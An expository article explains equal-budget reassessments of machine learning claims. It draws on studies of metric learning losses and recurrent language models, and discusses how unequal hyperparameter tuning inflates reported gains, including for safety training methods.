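# Equal-Budget Reassessments of Deep Learning Claims and What They Mean for Comparing Safety Training Methods

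## What an equal-budget reassessment is

An equal-budget reassessment reruns a published comparison between a new machine learning method and an older one, the baseline, with comparable effort spent on tuning each method (searching for good settings). Papers that introduce a method usually report that it beats the baseline. The new method may be better, or its authors may have tuned it more thoroughly than the baseline, and the published scores alone don't show how much each contributed to the gap. Giving both methods the same amount of tuning shows how much of the gap remains.

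Five fields of deep learning, the branch of machine learning that trains many-layered neural networks, each have a main study of this kind or close to it:

- Metric learning trains a network to place similar items close together; Musgrave, Belongie and Lim (2020), in *A Metric Learning Reality Check*, re-examined its methods.
- Language modeling predicts the next word or character of a text; Melis, Dyer and Blunsom (2017), in *On the State of the Art of Evaluation in Neural Language Models*, retuned three network designs.
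- Generative adversarial networks (GANs) learn to produce images by pitting a network that makes samples against one that tries to spot them; Lucic, Kurach and colleagues (2017), in *Are GANs Created Equal?*, compared the main variants.
- Recommender systems rank items for each user; Ferrari Dacrema, Boglio and colleagues (2021), in *A Troubling Analysis of Reproducibility and Progress in Recommender Systems Research*, set neural methods against tuned older ones.
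- Deep reinforcement learning trains a network through rewards for its actions; Henderson, Islam and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters*, studied how chance, settings and code alter results, which is a neighboring question to retuning at a shared budget.

### The vocabulary of tuning

A *hyperparameter* is a setting that someone chooses before training, such as the learning rate (the size of the steps by which training adjusts a network). Training then sets the model's parameters. *Hyperparameter Optimization in Machine Learning* (Franceschi, Donini and colleagues, 2024) takes an example from a 2015 experiment by Yogatama and colleagues, which used logistic regression to classify product reviews as positive or negative. Logistic regression adds up learned weights for the words and phrases in a text. The experiment had seven hyperparameters, including the length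 of phrases to count, whether to drop very common words, how strongly to penalize large weights and when to stop training.

A *configuration* is one complete choice of all seven values, and a *trial* is one training run of a configuration during tuning. The *search space* is the set of hyperparameters that tuning may vary, with the range allowed for each; the penalty on large weights, for instance, could lie anywhere from 10⁻⁵ to 10⁵. The *tuning budget* is the amount of searching the researcher does for a good configuration, most simply measured in trials. With all seven hyperparameters tuned, the plain model classified 91.56% of the reviews correctly, compared with 91.58% and 92.22% for two convolutional neural networks, a type of model that was then the state of the art. Franceschi and colleagues attribute part of this success to the search space, because Yogatama's team also tuned the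 way of extracting phrases, which other researchers had fixed in advance.

Tuning also needs a score by which to pick the winner, the *selection metric*, and data on which to compute it. Write A(D, λ) for the model that results from training on data D with configuration λ, and M for the selection metric. Given T trials, tuning picks

λ* = the λ among λ₁, …, λ_T with the best M(A(D, λ), V),

where V is the *validation set*, data held out from training. The paper should then report the score of A(D, λ*) on a separate *test set* that played no part in the choice. The separation matters because the best of many scores is partly a lucky score, and luck on one set of examples does not carry over to another.

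Ignoring this rule may do less harm than textbooks suggest. For *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026) trained 36,000 models on five benchmarks. In each run they drew 30 configurations, trained a model with each, and picked one winner by validation accuracy and another by test accuracy. Picking by test accuracy inflated the test score. But across three of the benchmarks, the average inflation was smaller than the ordinary spread between runs in 20 of 24 pairings of a network with a benchmark, and the ranking of the models barely changed as long as they were all tuned the same way. A model tuned on the test set still has an advantage over one tuned on the validation set, so the damage to a ranking, as opposed to a headline score, comes mostly from tuning the models differently.

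Scores vary between training runs even when the configuration is fixed, because training typically starts from random weights and uses the data in random order. The *random seed* is the number that determines these choices, so repeating a run with other seeds shows how much the score varies by chance.

The studies repeatedly use two search procedures, random search and Bayesian optimization. Random search draws a value for each hyperparameter at random from its range, trains the model, and repeats until the budget runs out, then selects the best configuration. No trial depends on another, so they can all run at once. Bayesian optimization uses past trials to choose the next. It fits a surrogate, a statistical model that is fast to run and predicts the scores of untried configurations, with an uncertainty for each prediction. An acquisition function then rates the candidates. *Hyperparameter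 Optimization* (2021) describes this rating as a trade-off between exploitation, which favors configurations with good predicted scores, and exploration, which favors those whose predictions are very uncertain, probably because no similar configuration has been tried. The top candidate becomes the next trial, and its result is used to update the surrogate. Bayesian optimization usually takes fewer trials than random search, but they must run largely in sequence. Franceschi and colleagues report that using it to tune the hyperparameters of AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, raised the program's win rate in self-play from 50% to 66.5%.

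Equal tuning depends on the search space as well as the number of trials. *Benchmarking Neural Network Training Algorithms* (2023), which proposes a competition between training algorithms, tests this with AdamW, a standard algorithm for adjusting a network's weights. It defines a narrow search space and a broad one that contains it, both reasonable at first sight, and simulates tuning with 20 trials in each. On ResNet-50, a common image classifier, the narrow space gave a median validation error of 23.3% and the broad one 24.3%. The broad space would have done at least as well with enough trials, because it included every setting in the narrow one, but 20 were too few. A researcher who happened to give the baseline the broad space would therefore have raised its median error by one percentage point without noticing.

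### Why the new method gets more tuning

This can happen without bad faith. A new method rarely works the first time, so its inventors spend months running it, lowering the learning rate, changing a layer and running it again. Each run is in effect a trial, because they learn from it which settings suit the method. By the time they begin the tuning their paper reports, they have already centered the search space on a good region and adapted the code, data processing and training schedule to the new method. They haven't done the same work for the baseline, and they often copy its settings from an earlier paper, where those settings may have been chosen for other data or a different network.

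Developing a method is therefore a form of tuning, but no one counts it. *Benchmarking Neural Network Training Algorithms* describes a researcher who tries 1,000 different methods on a few tasks and finds one that seems to work "without much tuning", although choosing that method was itself tuning. The paper also gives an example of how the baseline ends up at a disadvantage, in which a researcher picks a family of learning-rate schedules that works well with the new technique and never learns whether it suits the old one. When Melis and colleagues found that one design gained less from retuning than another, they thought it likely that its original authors had already tuned it more extensively, which they called "nearly unavoidable during model development". Incentives also favor unequal tuning, since the least careful comparison takes the least work and tends to produce the most impressive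 gap.

Direct evidence about which methods were tuned is harder to find because papers seldom report it. *Investigating Reproducibility in Deep Learning-Based Software Fault Prediction* (2024) surveyed articles on models that predict where software will contain faults. While 73% of the articles discussed tuning the proposed model, none gave the best hyperparameters for the baselines, and 94% did not give the ranges searched for the baselines' hyperparameters. The survey does not show whether the baselines were left untuned or were tuned without this being reported.

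*Tune It or Don't Use It* (2021), a study of image classification from small datasets, comes closer to an equal-budget reassessment. Its experimenters tuned a plain baseline and scored roughly 12, 6 and 18 percentage points higher than earlier papers had reported for the same baseline on similar set-ups. When they also tuned the methods those papers had proposed, their scores differed much less from the published ones. One would expect this pattern if the earlier researchers had tuned their own methods almost fully and left the baseline on default settings, although the set-ups matched only approximately. Differences in skill can add to the effect. In *Black Magic in Deep Learning* (2020), a study of how people tune networks by hand, the accuracy experts reached differed by as much as 5% because of their choice of hyperparameters alone.

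Some papers do tune their baselines. *Automating ML for Science* (2026) rebuilt twenty baselines from scientific benchmarks and found that the source papers had tuned ten of them, seven by an explicit search, and had run the other ten with fixed settings. However, these baselines were reference models published along with a benchmark, by researchers who had no competing method to promote.

### Replication and reassessment

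An equal-budget reassessment tests whether a new method's reported gap over the baseline remains when both get the same tuning budget. This differs from a replication, which tests only whether the reported numbers recur. Suppose a paper reports an accuracy of 80% for its new method and 75% for the baseline. A second laboratory runs the paper's code and gets the same numbers, so the replication succeeds. The laboratory then gives the baseline as many tuning trials as the new method had, and the baseline rises to 79.5%. The paper's numbers were correct, but its claim fails the reassessment because nine tenths of the gap came from unequal tuning.

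The reverse can happen too. If the second laboratory gets only 77% for the new method, it has failed to replicate the reported score. But if the equally tuned baseline reaches only 72% in the same laboratory, the claim that the new method is better by five points still holds.

The literature does not use terms for replication consistently. In *What Do Machine Learning Researchers Mean by "Reproducible"?*, Raff, Benaroch and colleagues (2024) reviewed 101 papers and distinguished three meanings. Repeatability means that the original authors get their results again from their own code and data. Reproducibility means that another team gets those results from the same code and data. Replicability means that another team gets matching results with different code or data. All three are replications in the broad sense used above. Their scheme puts work on tuning budgets under a separate heading,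 model selection, which concerns how to decide which of two methods is better. They also warn that a strictly reproducible result may still be meaningless if the original comparison was faulty, and their leading example is metric learning.

*From Model Performance to Claim* (Kou, 2024) makes nearly the same distinction, separating model performance replicability, which means getting the same performance in a second study, from claim replicability, which means being able to make the same claim. On this view, a paper makes several claims, and each can hold or fail separately. For example, "our method reaches 80%" and "our method beats the baseline" are two claims, and a reassessment mainly tests the second.

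### What can come of it

A reassessment can have four outcomes. In the example, the gap persists if the retuned baseline stays near 75% and shrinks if the baseline rises to 78%. The gap vanishes if the baseline gets close enough to 80% that a different random seed could explain the remaining difference, and it reverses if the baseline exceeds 80%.

If the gap vanishes, there is one less reason to prefer the new method, but the method isn't necessarily worthless, since it may still need less compute to run or be easier to tune. The result also holds only for the budget, search space and data of the reassessment. A method with many hyperparameters may need more trials than a simple one to reach its best performance. The people who run a reassessment also make choices that could affect the result. Melis and colleagues conceded that they could not rule out that their set-up favored one of the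 designs.

Gaps do sometimes persist. In *Automating ML for Science*, AI agents tried to improve on the twenty baselines. To check whether tuning could account for the gains, the experimenters gave the same agent the same hardware and the same 12 hours, but let it change only hyperparameters. Tuning alone recovered a small fraction of the improvement. On one benchmark, the unrestricted agent had replaced the underlying network, which the tuning-only agent was not allowed to do.

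### Safety training methods

Safety training methods are meant to make a model's behavior safer, and there are several families of them for language models. Preference training uses judgments about which of two answers is better to shift the model toward the preferred kind. Refusal training uses examples in which the right response to a dangerous request is to decline it. Unlearning is meant to remove specific knowledge, such as the steps for making a weapon, and leave the rest intact. All of these methods have hyperparameters, such as the learning rate and training length. A paper that introduces a new method typically compares it with older ones, so the comparison is open to the same doubt about tuning.

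Safety training methods also have to be scored on utility, the model's ability to do its ordinary tasks, because a model can avoid helping attackers by refusing every request, which would make it useless. Tuning for safety alone could select a configuration that loses most of that ability. Franceschi and colleagues describe two general ways to handle more than one score: tune for several at once, or tune for one and require a minimum on the other. In either case, the baseline has to be tuned the same way as the new method.

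Lucic and colleagues wanted a fair comparison of GANs to help practitioners choose among many algorithms and to show researchers which modifications matter and which help only in theory. Both reasons also apply to safety training methods, where more is at stake. A developer who relies on a false ranking could adopt a method that needs more computation or human labeling, or reduces utility more, but protects people no better than the older method would have with proper tuning.

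## Checking where the baseline's numbers came from: metric learning

The first question about a published gap is who measured the baseline's score. Researchers who introduce a new method often copy that score from an earlier paper instead of training the baseline themselves, so any mistake in the earlier training run carries over into the new comparison. This happened widely in metric learning, where for years many papers measured progress against the same few copied scores.

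A metric learning model turns each image into an embedding, a list of numbers that gives the image a position in space, and is trained to place similar images close together. To search a photo collection, the system embeds the query image and returns the images nearest to it. This should also work for classes that were absent from training, so the standard benchmarks use half the classes for training and the other half for testing. The three usual datasets are CUB200 (11,788 photos of 200 bird species), Cars196 (16,185 photos of 196 car models) and Stanford Online Products, or SOP (about 120,000 photos of 22,634 products). The most common score is Precision@1, also called Recall@1, the percentage of queries whose nearest neighbor belongs to the same class as the query.

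Many of the new methods in this field were new loss functions, the formulas that training minimizes. The contrastive loss, from 2006, works on pairs of images. Musgrave and colleagues write it as

L_contrastive = [d_p − m_pos]₊ + [m_neg − d_n]₊

where d_p is the distance between two images of the same class, d_n is the distance between two images of different classes, and [x]₊ is x if x is positive and zero otherwise. The loss reaches zero when same-class pairs are closer than m_pos and different-class pairs are further apart than m_neg. These thresholds are the same for every pair, even though some classes vary much more than others. The triplet loss, also from 2006, avoids this by comparing distances with each other:

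L_triplet = [d_ap − d_an + m]₊

A triplet consists of an anchor image, a positive image of the same class at distance d_ap from the anchor, and a negative image of another class at distance d_an. The loss is zero when d_an exceeds d_ap by at least the margin m, a hyperparameter. If d_ap is 0.5 and d_an is 0.8, a margin of 0.1 gives zero loss, so the triplet doesn't change the model. A margin of 1 gives a loss of 0.7, so the triplet keeps changing the model even though the model already ranks it correctly.

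### How a few low scores spread

Musgrave and colleagues reviewed the results tables of the papers whose methods they planned to test. Many of these papers reported relative improvements of more than 100% over the contrastive loss and nearly 50% over the triplet loss. A relative improvement is the gain divided by the baseline's score, so a baseline score that is too low inflates it by both increasing the gain and reducing the divisor.

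Some of the low baseline scores seem to come from Song, Xiang and colleagues (2015), in *Deep Metric Learning via Lifted Structured Feature Embedding*, a paper presented at a conference in 2016. Networks train on batches, small groups of images that they process together, and Song's team proposed a loss that uses all the pairs in a batch. Their versions of the older losses used far fewer. From a batch of 128 images the contrastive loss got 64 pairs, out of 8,128 possible ones, and from a batch of 120 the triplet loss got 40 triplets. They also set the margin to 1, whereas Musgrave and colleagues found that about 0.1 tends to work best for the triplet loss. (The two margins are not on quite the same scale, because Song's formula squares the distances.)

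The small number of pairs served a purpose in that paper, where Song and colleagues were arguing that existing training methods wasted most of each batch. Researchers testing other ideas then copied the scores as if they showed what the contrastive and triplet losses could do. *Attention-based Ensemble for Deep Metric Learning* (2018) lists the contrastive loss at 26.4% on CUB200, 21.7% on Cars196 and 42.0% on SOP, citing Song's paper. *Contrastive Bayesian Analysis for Deep Metric Learning* (2022) repeats the 26.4% and 21.7%, two years after Musgrave's team explained what was wrong with them. One of the newer methods in its table scores 65.8% on CUB200, an apparent improvement of 149%, but it uses a different network and an embedding four times as long.

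Anyone could have noticed that the copied scores were implausible. Networks in this field have already learned to recognize everyday objects from ImageNet, a large photo collection, before metric learning starts. According to Musgrave and colleagues, GoogleNet, the network that Song's team used, scores 41.1% on CUB200, 33.9% on Cars196 and 45.2% on SOP before metric learning. If the copied scores were right, training with the contrastive loss had made the network worse by 15, 12 and 3 points. Embedding size could explain part of the drop, because Musgrave's GoogleNet scores are for 512 numbers per image and the copied ones are for 128. But when Musgrave's team cut the embeddings of a similar network from 512 to 128, its scores fell by only 0.5, 3.6 and 3.5 points. That might account for the drop on SOP, but hardly for those on CUB200 and Cars196.

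Some researchers trained the baseline themselves. *Deep Metric Learning with Hierarchical Triplet Loss* (2018) reports 55.9% on CUB200 for its own run of the plain triplet loss and 57.1% for the new method, a gain of 1.2 points. Compared with the 36.1% that other papers copied for the triplet loss, the new method would have appeared to gain 21 points.

### What else changed along with the loss

Rerunning the baseline doesn't help much if the new method uses a better network. Before any metric training, BN-Inception, an improved version of GoogleNet, scores 51.1% on CUB200, ten points more than GoogleNet. Musgrave and colleagues describe a widely cited 2017 paper that claimed huge gains with ResNet50 over competitors that used GoogleNet. They report that ResNet50 scores 48.7% before metric training, so they attribute much of the gain to the network.

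The size of this head start depends on how one measures it. In *Revisiting Training Strategies and Generalization Performance in Deep Metric Learning*, Roth, Milbich and colleagues (2020) put a randomly initialized layer at the end of each network, whereas Musgrave's team had compressed the output statistically. In their tests, ResNet50 scored 43.8% on CUB200 and GoogleNet scored 45.4%. But both groups found BN-Inception ahead of GoogleNet on all three datasets, so a comparison that switches between those two networks cannot isolate the effect of the loss.

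Some differences appear only in the code. Musgrave and colleagues found that the code for one 2019 paper froze the network's batch normalization parameters, which rescale the signals between layers. The paper didn't mention this, although a comment in the code put the benefit at 2 points on CUB200. Other papers described a simple way of cropping the training images, but their code used a more elaborate one that helps prevent overfitting. Gains over earlier methods were often in the low single digits, so such details could account for much of a reported improvement.

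Most of the papers also had no validation set. Researchers trained on the first half of the classes, checked accuracy on the second half at regular intervals, and reported the best result. They therefore used test accuracy to choose both the hyperparameters and when to stop training. Experiments by Fregonara and colleagues suggest that this need not change the ranking if every method is treated the same way. But a copied baseline isn't, because its score stays fixed while researchers keep adjusting the new method's settings and checking the test results.

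### The reassessment

Musgrave and colleagues tested 13 losses, and tested one of them again with a mining step that picks the most informative pairs from each batch. For every loss, they trained the same network, BN-Inception, with the same image processing, batches of 32 images and embeddings of 128 numbers.

Each loss got 50 trials of Bayesian optimization. Each trial split the training classes into four parts and used four training runs, each validating on a different part and training on the other three, so one search took 200 runs. No run trained on its own validation classes, so the search favored settings that work on unfamiliar classes, which the test also uses. The paper reports averages over 10 final runs with the best configuration, with 95% confidence intervals.

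Each final run produces four models, one for each division of the training classes. In the separated setting, the score is the average of the four. In the concatenated setting, the four embeddings of an image form a single embedding of 512 numbers, which generally scores higher. These are some of the concatenated results for Precision@1, in percent:

| Loss | Year | CUB200 | Cars196 | SOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
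| No metric training | – | 51.05 | 46.89 | 50.71 |
| Contrastive | 2006 | 68.13 | 81.78 | 73.12 |
| Triplet | 2006 | 64.24 | 79.13 | 72.65 |
| Margin | 2017 | 63.60 | 81.16 | 70.99 |
| CosFace | 2018 | 67.32 | 85.52 | 75.79 |
| ArcFace | 2019 | 67.50 | 85.44 | 76.20 |
| FastAP | 2019 | 63.17 | 78.45 | 72.59 |

On CUB200, the 2006 contrastive loss has the highest score. In the separated setting, ArcFace scores higher, 60.17% to 59.73%, but the confidence intervals overlap. The new losses published in the thirteen years after the contrastive loss produced no clear gain in Precision@1 on this dataset.

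The contrastive loss does trail on the other two datasets, by 3.7 points to CosFace on Cars196 and by 3.1 points to ArcFace on SOP, with confidence intervals of less than half a point either way. Musgrave and colleagues call the improvements over time "marginal at best", which is fair next to claims of doubled accuracy, since these gaps amount to relative gains of less than 5%. But on Cars196, CosFace still avoids about a fifth of the errors that the contrastive loss makes, an improvement that someone building an image search might well want.

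The rise in the contrastive loss's score on CUB200 from 26.4% to 68.13% can't all be credited to tuning, because the network, the embedding size and the number of pairs also changed. The table compares losses under one set-up but doesn't show how much each correction contributed.

Precision@1 also misses some differences between models, because it looks only at the nearest neighbor. Musgrave and colleagues therefore added a stricter score, MAP@R. If the collection holds R images of the right class, then

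MAP@R = (1/R) · Σ P(i), for i from 1 to R,

where P(i) is the share of correct images among the first i results if result i is itself correct, and zero otherwise. Suppose R is 10. A search whose first and tenth results are correct scores (1 + 2/10)/10, or 12%, while a search with ten correct results scores 100%. Precision@1 gives both 100%. The stricter score leads to much the same verdict on the contrastive loss, which reaches 26.53% on CUB200 against 26.70% for the best loss, but 24.89% against 28.07% on Cars196.

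### Was the reassessment itself fair?

Musgrave and colleagues fixed the main network's learning rate at 10⁻⁶ and the batch size at 32 for every loss instead of tuning them, so a loss that needed other values would have scored below its best.

FastAP was the weakest loss on CUB200, but it caught up with the rest when the team repeated the experiment there with batches of 256. The other results stayed roughly the same. FastAP is designed to optimize the ranking of images within each batch, so small batches may give it too few images to rank.

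A later study suggests that batch size matters more widely. In *All You Need to Know About Training Image Retrieval Models*, Berton, Musgrave and Masone (2025) tried 34 losses, searching over learning rates for each, then kept the best 12 and ran every later experiment with three random seeds. Losses that compare images directly, such as the contrastive and triplet losses, overtook losses that learn to predict classes, such as CosFace and ArcFace, at batch sizes of around 256 to 512. The leading losses on SOP in the 2020 study were all class-predicting, so its batches of 32 may have helped them. On CUB200 and Cars196, Berton and colleagues found that the choice of loss matters little and that the results are noisy.

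They also found that a poor learning rate has "catastrophic consequences", but that 10⁻⁶, the value fixed in the 2020 study, was a good choice on average. This only partly supports the earlier design, because the newer study used a different network and optimizer and shares an author with the older one. The newer study also left the losses' own hyperparameters at a software library's defaults, which the team had found to be near optimal in almost all cases.

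The best independent check is a study by Roth and colleagues, concurrent with Musgrave's. They compared 14 losses on ResNet50, tuned each with a small search around the values its inventors had proposed, and averaged five runs. They too concluded that the methods perform much more alike than the literature suggests. Musgrave and colleagues object that this study did not address test-set feedback and searched only near the original values. A narrow search can leave a baseline poorly tuned if its published setting was a bad one.

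The two studies agree more on how close the losses' scores are than on how the losses rank. The margin loss, a 2017 variant of the contrastive loss, came last on SOP in Musgrave's experiments. In Roth's, it was one of the two best losses on average and beat the contrastive loss by 1.6 points on CUB200, 4.1 on Cars196 and 5.2 on SOP. One likely reason for the disagreement is the choice of training examples. Roth and colleagues used a sampling method that picks negatives at a wide range of distances. With the plain triplet loss, this method scored 77.39% on SOP, compared with 67.86% for random sampling, which is a larger difference than most of those between losses. Neither study supports a precise ranking of losses, but together they make the claims of doubled accuracy untenable.

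Later researchers have adopted some of these practices. *Realigned Softmax Warping for Deep Metric Learning* (2024) includes an appendix modeled on Musgrave's study. For it, the team reran selected rival losses alongside their own and reported confidence intervals over 10 runs, but they left a full reassessment of recent losses to future work. The benchmarks have also aged. Berton and colleagues found that DINO-v2, a newer general-purpose image model, does about as well on CUB200 without metric training as with it.

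### Checks on a results table

A reader can catch many of these problems without training anything. *Variance & Greediness* (Zeng, Niu and colleagues, 2026) has a recent table to practice on, which compares seven losses on five datasets by training a small network on top of a frozen image model.

- Look for a citation beside the baseline's score. It often means that the researchers copied the number, and the cited paper should then give the settings behind it. Zeng and colleagues ran all seven losses themselves. Whether they should have included other baselines is a separate matter, which the section on recommender systems takes up.
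- Compare the baseline with the same model before training. A score below that level suggests a faulty run. Zeng's table has no row for the frozen model alone, so it is impossible to tell which losses helped.
- Make sure that the network, embedding size and data split match. They do within Zeng's table. But its CUB200 split has 5,994 training and 5,794 test images, where the usual split by class has 5,864 and 5,924, so its scores are not comparable with those of Musgrave or Roth.
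- See how the same method does in other papers, at least relative to its rivals. ArcFace is among the best losses on Cars196 in Musgrave's results, but in Zeng's it reaches 13% there, while the leading loss reaches 43%. The table also gives 11% for a loss called N-pair and 24% for one called InfoNCE, which Musgrave and colleagues treat as two names for the same loss. Gaps like these point to the settings or the code. The same comparison is useful for language models trained by reinforcement learning, where baselines can also be underreported.
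- Find out which methods the researchers tuned, and on what data. Zeng and colleagues mention tuning on validation data only for the margin of the contrastive and triplet losses, and they give one learning rate for everything. Berton and colleagues found that ArcFace needs a far higher rate for its class-predicting layer than for the rest of the network, which may explain its poor score.
- Compare the gap with the variation between runs. Zeng and colleagues name the contrastive loss as the leader on CIFAR-10, a set of small photos in ten classes, yet their table has it at 92.48% and a supervised variant at 92.72%. They report no repeated runs, so a different random seed might be enough to reverse the order.

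## Deciding what to hold equal: language modeling

Researchers who run the baseline themselves still have to decide what counts as comparable tuning. In the metric learning study, Musgrave and colleagues could simply count trials, because every loss trained the same network and a trial cost about the same for each. But methods often differ in speed, size and number of hyperparameters, and giving them equal amounts of one resource then gives them unequal amounts of another. There are six main candidates for the unit of equality:

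- Equal trials favor methods with few hyperparameters. They also favor slow methods, because a long run counts as one trial just as a short one does.
- Equal training compute, measured in arithmetic operations, favors methods that need few operations per step. It ignores how quickly the hardware can carry them out.
- Equal wall-clock time favors methods with well-optimized code, so the verdict can change with the software or the processor.
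- Equal data favors methods that do more computation on each example.
- Equal parameter counts favor designs that do more computation with each parameter.
- Equal expertise means that the same person or the same automatic tuner handles every method. It favors the methods that this person knows best. An automatic tuner reduces the problem, but someone still has to choose the search space.

Limits on trials and expertise apply to the search for a configuration, while limits on data and parameter counts usually apply to each training run. Limits on compute and time can apply to either. Anyone comparing methods therefore needs to decide at least how large a run may be and how much searching each method gets.

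### Three recurrent cells at equal size

Melis and colleagues compared three recurrent networks. A recurrent network reads a text one word at a time and keeps a state, a list of numbers that summarizes the words so far. The three networks differ in their cells, the part that updates the state. The Long Short-Term Memory (LSTM), from 1997, has gates that control how much of the old state to keep and how much new information to add. The Recurrent Highway Network (RHN), from 2016, runs several processing steps between one word and the next. Neural architecture search (NAS) produced the third cell, also in 2016. A program tried thousands of cells and kept the one that did best on Penn Treebank, a small collection of newspaper text.

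The usual score for such models is perplexity. For a test text of N words,

perplexity = exp( −(1/N) · Σ ln p(wᵢ | w₁, …, wᵢ₋₁) ),

where p is the probability that the model gave to the word that actually came next. A model that gives every correct word a probability of 1/60 has a perplexity of 60, as if it were choosing blindly among 60 words each time. Lower is better.

In the published scores on Penn Treebank, the two newer cells, RHN and NAS, both beat the LSTM. An LSTM with 28 million parameters had a perplexity of 69.0, compared with 65.4 for an RHN with 24 million and 64.0 for a NAS model with 25 million.

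Melis and colleagues gave each model the same number of parameters, either 10 or 24 million, and tuned it with Google's Vizier, an automatic tuner that used Bayesian optimization. Vizier adjusted six hyperparameters: the learning rate, the share of parameters used for word embeddings rather than the cell, a penalty on large weights, and three rates of dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training to prevent overfitting. LSTMs with several layers had a seventh, for dropout between the layers. The team ran the tuner until its results seemed to have converged, rather than for a fixed number of trials. This took about 1,500 trials for a four-layer LSTM.

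The table gives the best test result for each cell, with 24 million parameters on the two word-level datasets and 46 million on Enwik8.

| Cell | Penn Treebank, published | Penn Treebank, retuned | WikiText-2, retuned | Enwik8, retuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 69.0 | 58.3 | 65.9 | 1.30 |
| NAS | 64.0 | 59.7 | 69.8 | 1.33 |
| RHN | 65.4 | 62.2 | 75.6 | 1.30 |

On Penn Treebank, the LSTM went from last place to first. Its perplexity fell by 10.7 points, the NAS model's by 4.3 and the RHN's by 3.2. Melis and colleagues credit careful model specification as well as tuning, so better hyperparameters may not explain all of the LSTM's gain. They attribute the RHN's smaller gain to its inventors having already tuned it.

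To judge which gaps were real, the team retrained their best configurations with different random seeds. Chance accounted for differences of about 0.4 points on Penn Treebank and 0.5 on WikiText-2, and they concluded that a gap of 1.0 was statistically robust. The LSTM's lead of 1.4 points over NAS on Penn Treebank exceeds this threshold, but the LSTM had an advantage because the team tried it with one, two and four layers and NAS with only one. With one layer each, the LSTM scored 59.5 and NAS 59.7, a difference small enough to be chance. The LSTM's 3.9-point lead over the RHN is more secure.

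WikiText-2, a set of Wikipedia articles about twice the size of Penn Treebank, separates the cells more clearly. It also shows how much a baseline can suffer when its settings were tuned on a different dataset. Earlier researchers had tuned their models on Penn Treebank and reused the settings on WikiText-2. When Melis and colleagues did the same with a one-layer LSTM, its perplexity was 76.3, compared with 65.9 after tuning on WikiText-2. With the reused settings, the LSTM would have been level with the RHN at the bottom of the table.

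Enwik8 consists of 100 million characters of raw Wikipedia data, and models predict one character at a time. The score is bits per character, the average of −log₂ p over the characters, and lower is again better. The LSTM and the RHN tied, and neither matched the 1.27 originally reported for an RHN of the same size. Melis and colleagues attribute this to training length, because they could run only 14 passes through the data, about a tenth of what the RHN had originally received. Equal but short training shows which cell is ahead at that point, and the order could change with more training. The paper describes the three cells as "closely matched on all three datasets", which is hard to reconcile with a gap of nearly 10 points on WikiText-2.

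The team also considered whether a simple grid search could have replaced the tuner. They found that most configurations came within 3 points of the best perplexity if every hyperparameter lay in the right 15–25% of its range. A grid with five values for each of six hyperparameters should include one such configuration. The paper gives the grid's size as 6⁵, or nearly 8,000 trials, but the correct figure is 5⁶, or 15,625. The correction strengthens the argument for the tuner, which found the best configuration with about a tenth as many trials.

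### Parallel evidence, and its limits

In the same year, Merity, Keskar and Socher (2017), in *Regularizing and Optimizing LSTM Language Models*, independently trained LSTMs to a perplexity of 57.3 on Penn Treebank and 65.8 on WikiText-2. They chose their hyperparameters by trial and error and used almost the same ones for both datasets. They also introduced new training techniques, including one that randomly drops recurrent weights. Without it, perplexity on Penn Treebank rose to 68.9.

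Two teams using different methods found that the published LSTM perplexities had been far too high, but only Melis and colleagues also retuned the newer cells. Merity and colleagues compared their carefully tuned LSTM with published scores for the RHN and NAS, which reverses the usual problem of comparing a tuned new design with copied scores for old ones. Their paper is therefore good evidence of what an LSTM can do but weaker evidence about the ranking.

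In their follow-up, *An Analysis of Neural Language Modeling at Multiple Scales*, Merity, Keskar and Socher (2018) trained an LSTM with 47 million parameters on Enwik8 for 50 passes through the data. It reached 1.232 bits per character, better than the RHN's published 1.27. The 14-pass limit in the earlier study had probably held the LSTM back, although other settings also differed.

The 2018 paper also shows that comparing models at equal parameter counts leaves out differences in speed. It compares the LSTM with the quasi-recurrent neural network (QRNN), which can process much of its input in parallel. On a character-level version of Penn Treebank, with 13.8 million parameters each, the LSTM scored 1.175 and the QRNN 1.187. In a timing test on a much larger dataset, the QRNN took 233 milliseconds per batch and the LSTM took 726. Merity and colleagues chose the QRNN for that dataset because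 of its speed.

Nothing in this work indicated that transformers would soon replace all three cells in language modeling. Transformers relate the words of a passage directly to one another instead of passing a state from word to word. Melis and colleagues took their results to support the view that recurrent cells have similar capacities and differ mainly in how easily they train. That may be right, but it applies only to close variants of one design. A tie among them is not evidence about a different kind of network, and a researcher who read it as a sign that architecture no longer mattered would have been badly wrong.

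### Methods with many hyperparameters

Tuning every method until it stops improving avoids having to choose a trial budget, but few researchers have the resources for thousands of runs per model. As one remedy, Melis and colleagues suggest defining "leagues" with fixed computational budgets. However, a fixed budget puts methods with more hyperparameters at a disadvantage.

A simple model shows how large this can be. Suppose that 30% of each hyperparameter's range is good, that a configuration works only if all its values are good, and that random search draws the values independently. With h hyperparameters and T trials, the chance of finding at least one good configuration is

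1 − (1 − 0.3ʰ)ᵀ.

For ten trials, this comes to 97% with one hyperparameter and 8% with four. The method with four would need about 440 trials to reach 97%. The gap is usually smaller for real methods, because many hyperparameters have little effect on the score, but methods with more hyperparameters are still at a disadvantage.

One objection is that such a comparison measures the search instead of the method. *On Empirical Comparisons of Optimizers for Deep Learning* (2019) makes this objection precise for optimizers, the algorithms that adjust a network's weights during training. Some optimizers include others as special cases. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the simplest, moves the weights in the direction that reduces the loss on the current batch. SGD with momentum also carries over part of its previous movement, and setting that part to zero gives plain SGD. The more general optimizer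 can do worse than its special case only if the search was too short, as with AdamW's broad and narrow search spaces.

The disadvantage is arguably fair, because users have to search for good settings too. In *Optimizer Benchmarking Needs to Account for Hyperparameter Tuning*, Teja S, Mai and colleagues (2019) point out that an optimizer that excels only within a very narrow range of settings may be less useful than one that is slightly worse at its best but good almost everywhere. They tested this on nine tasks with Adam, a forerunner of AdamW, tuning either all four of its hyperparameters or only the learning rate, with the rest left at their recommended values. On every classification task, tuning only the learning rate did better on average for budgets of up to 16 trials. With more trials, full tuning overtook it on three datasets but remained riskier, because its weaker searches ended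 with much lower scores. The team measured budgets in trials and report that their conclusions also hold for budgets measured in time.

*On Empirical Comparisons* holds that the theoretical ordering of optimizers does show up in practice. Teja S and colleagues reply that its experiments used search spaces chosen separately for each dataset, which assumes knowledge that a user with a new problem doesn't have. The two sides are largely answering different questions. Someone who will train one expensive model, with specialists to tune it, wants to know how good each method can get, while someone limited to ten runs wants to know what those runs will yield. Giving each method the same number of trials helps the second person but may mislead the first. Researchers can serve both by reporting the best score at each number of trials, as the next section explains.

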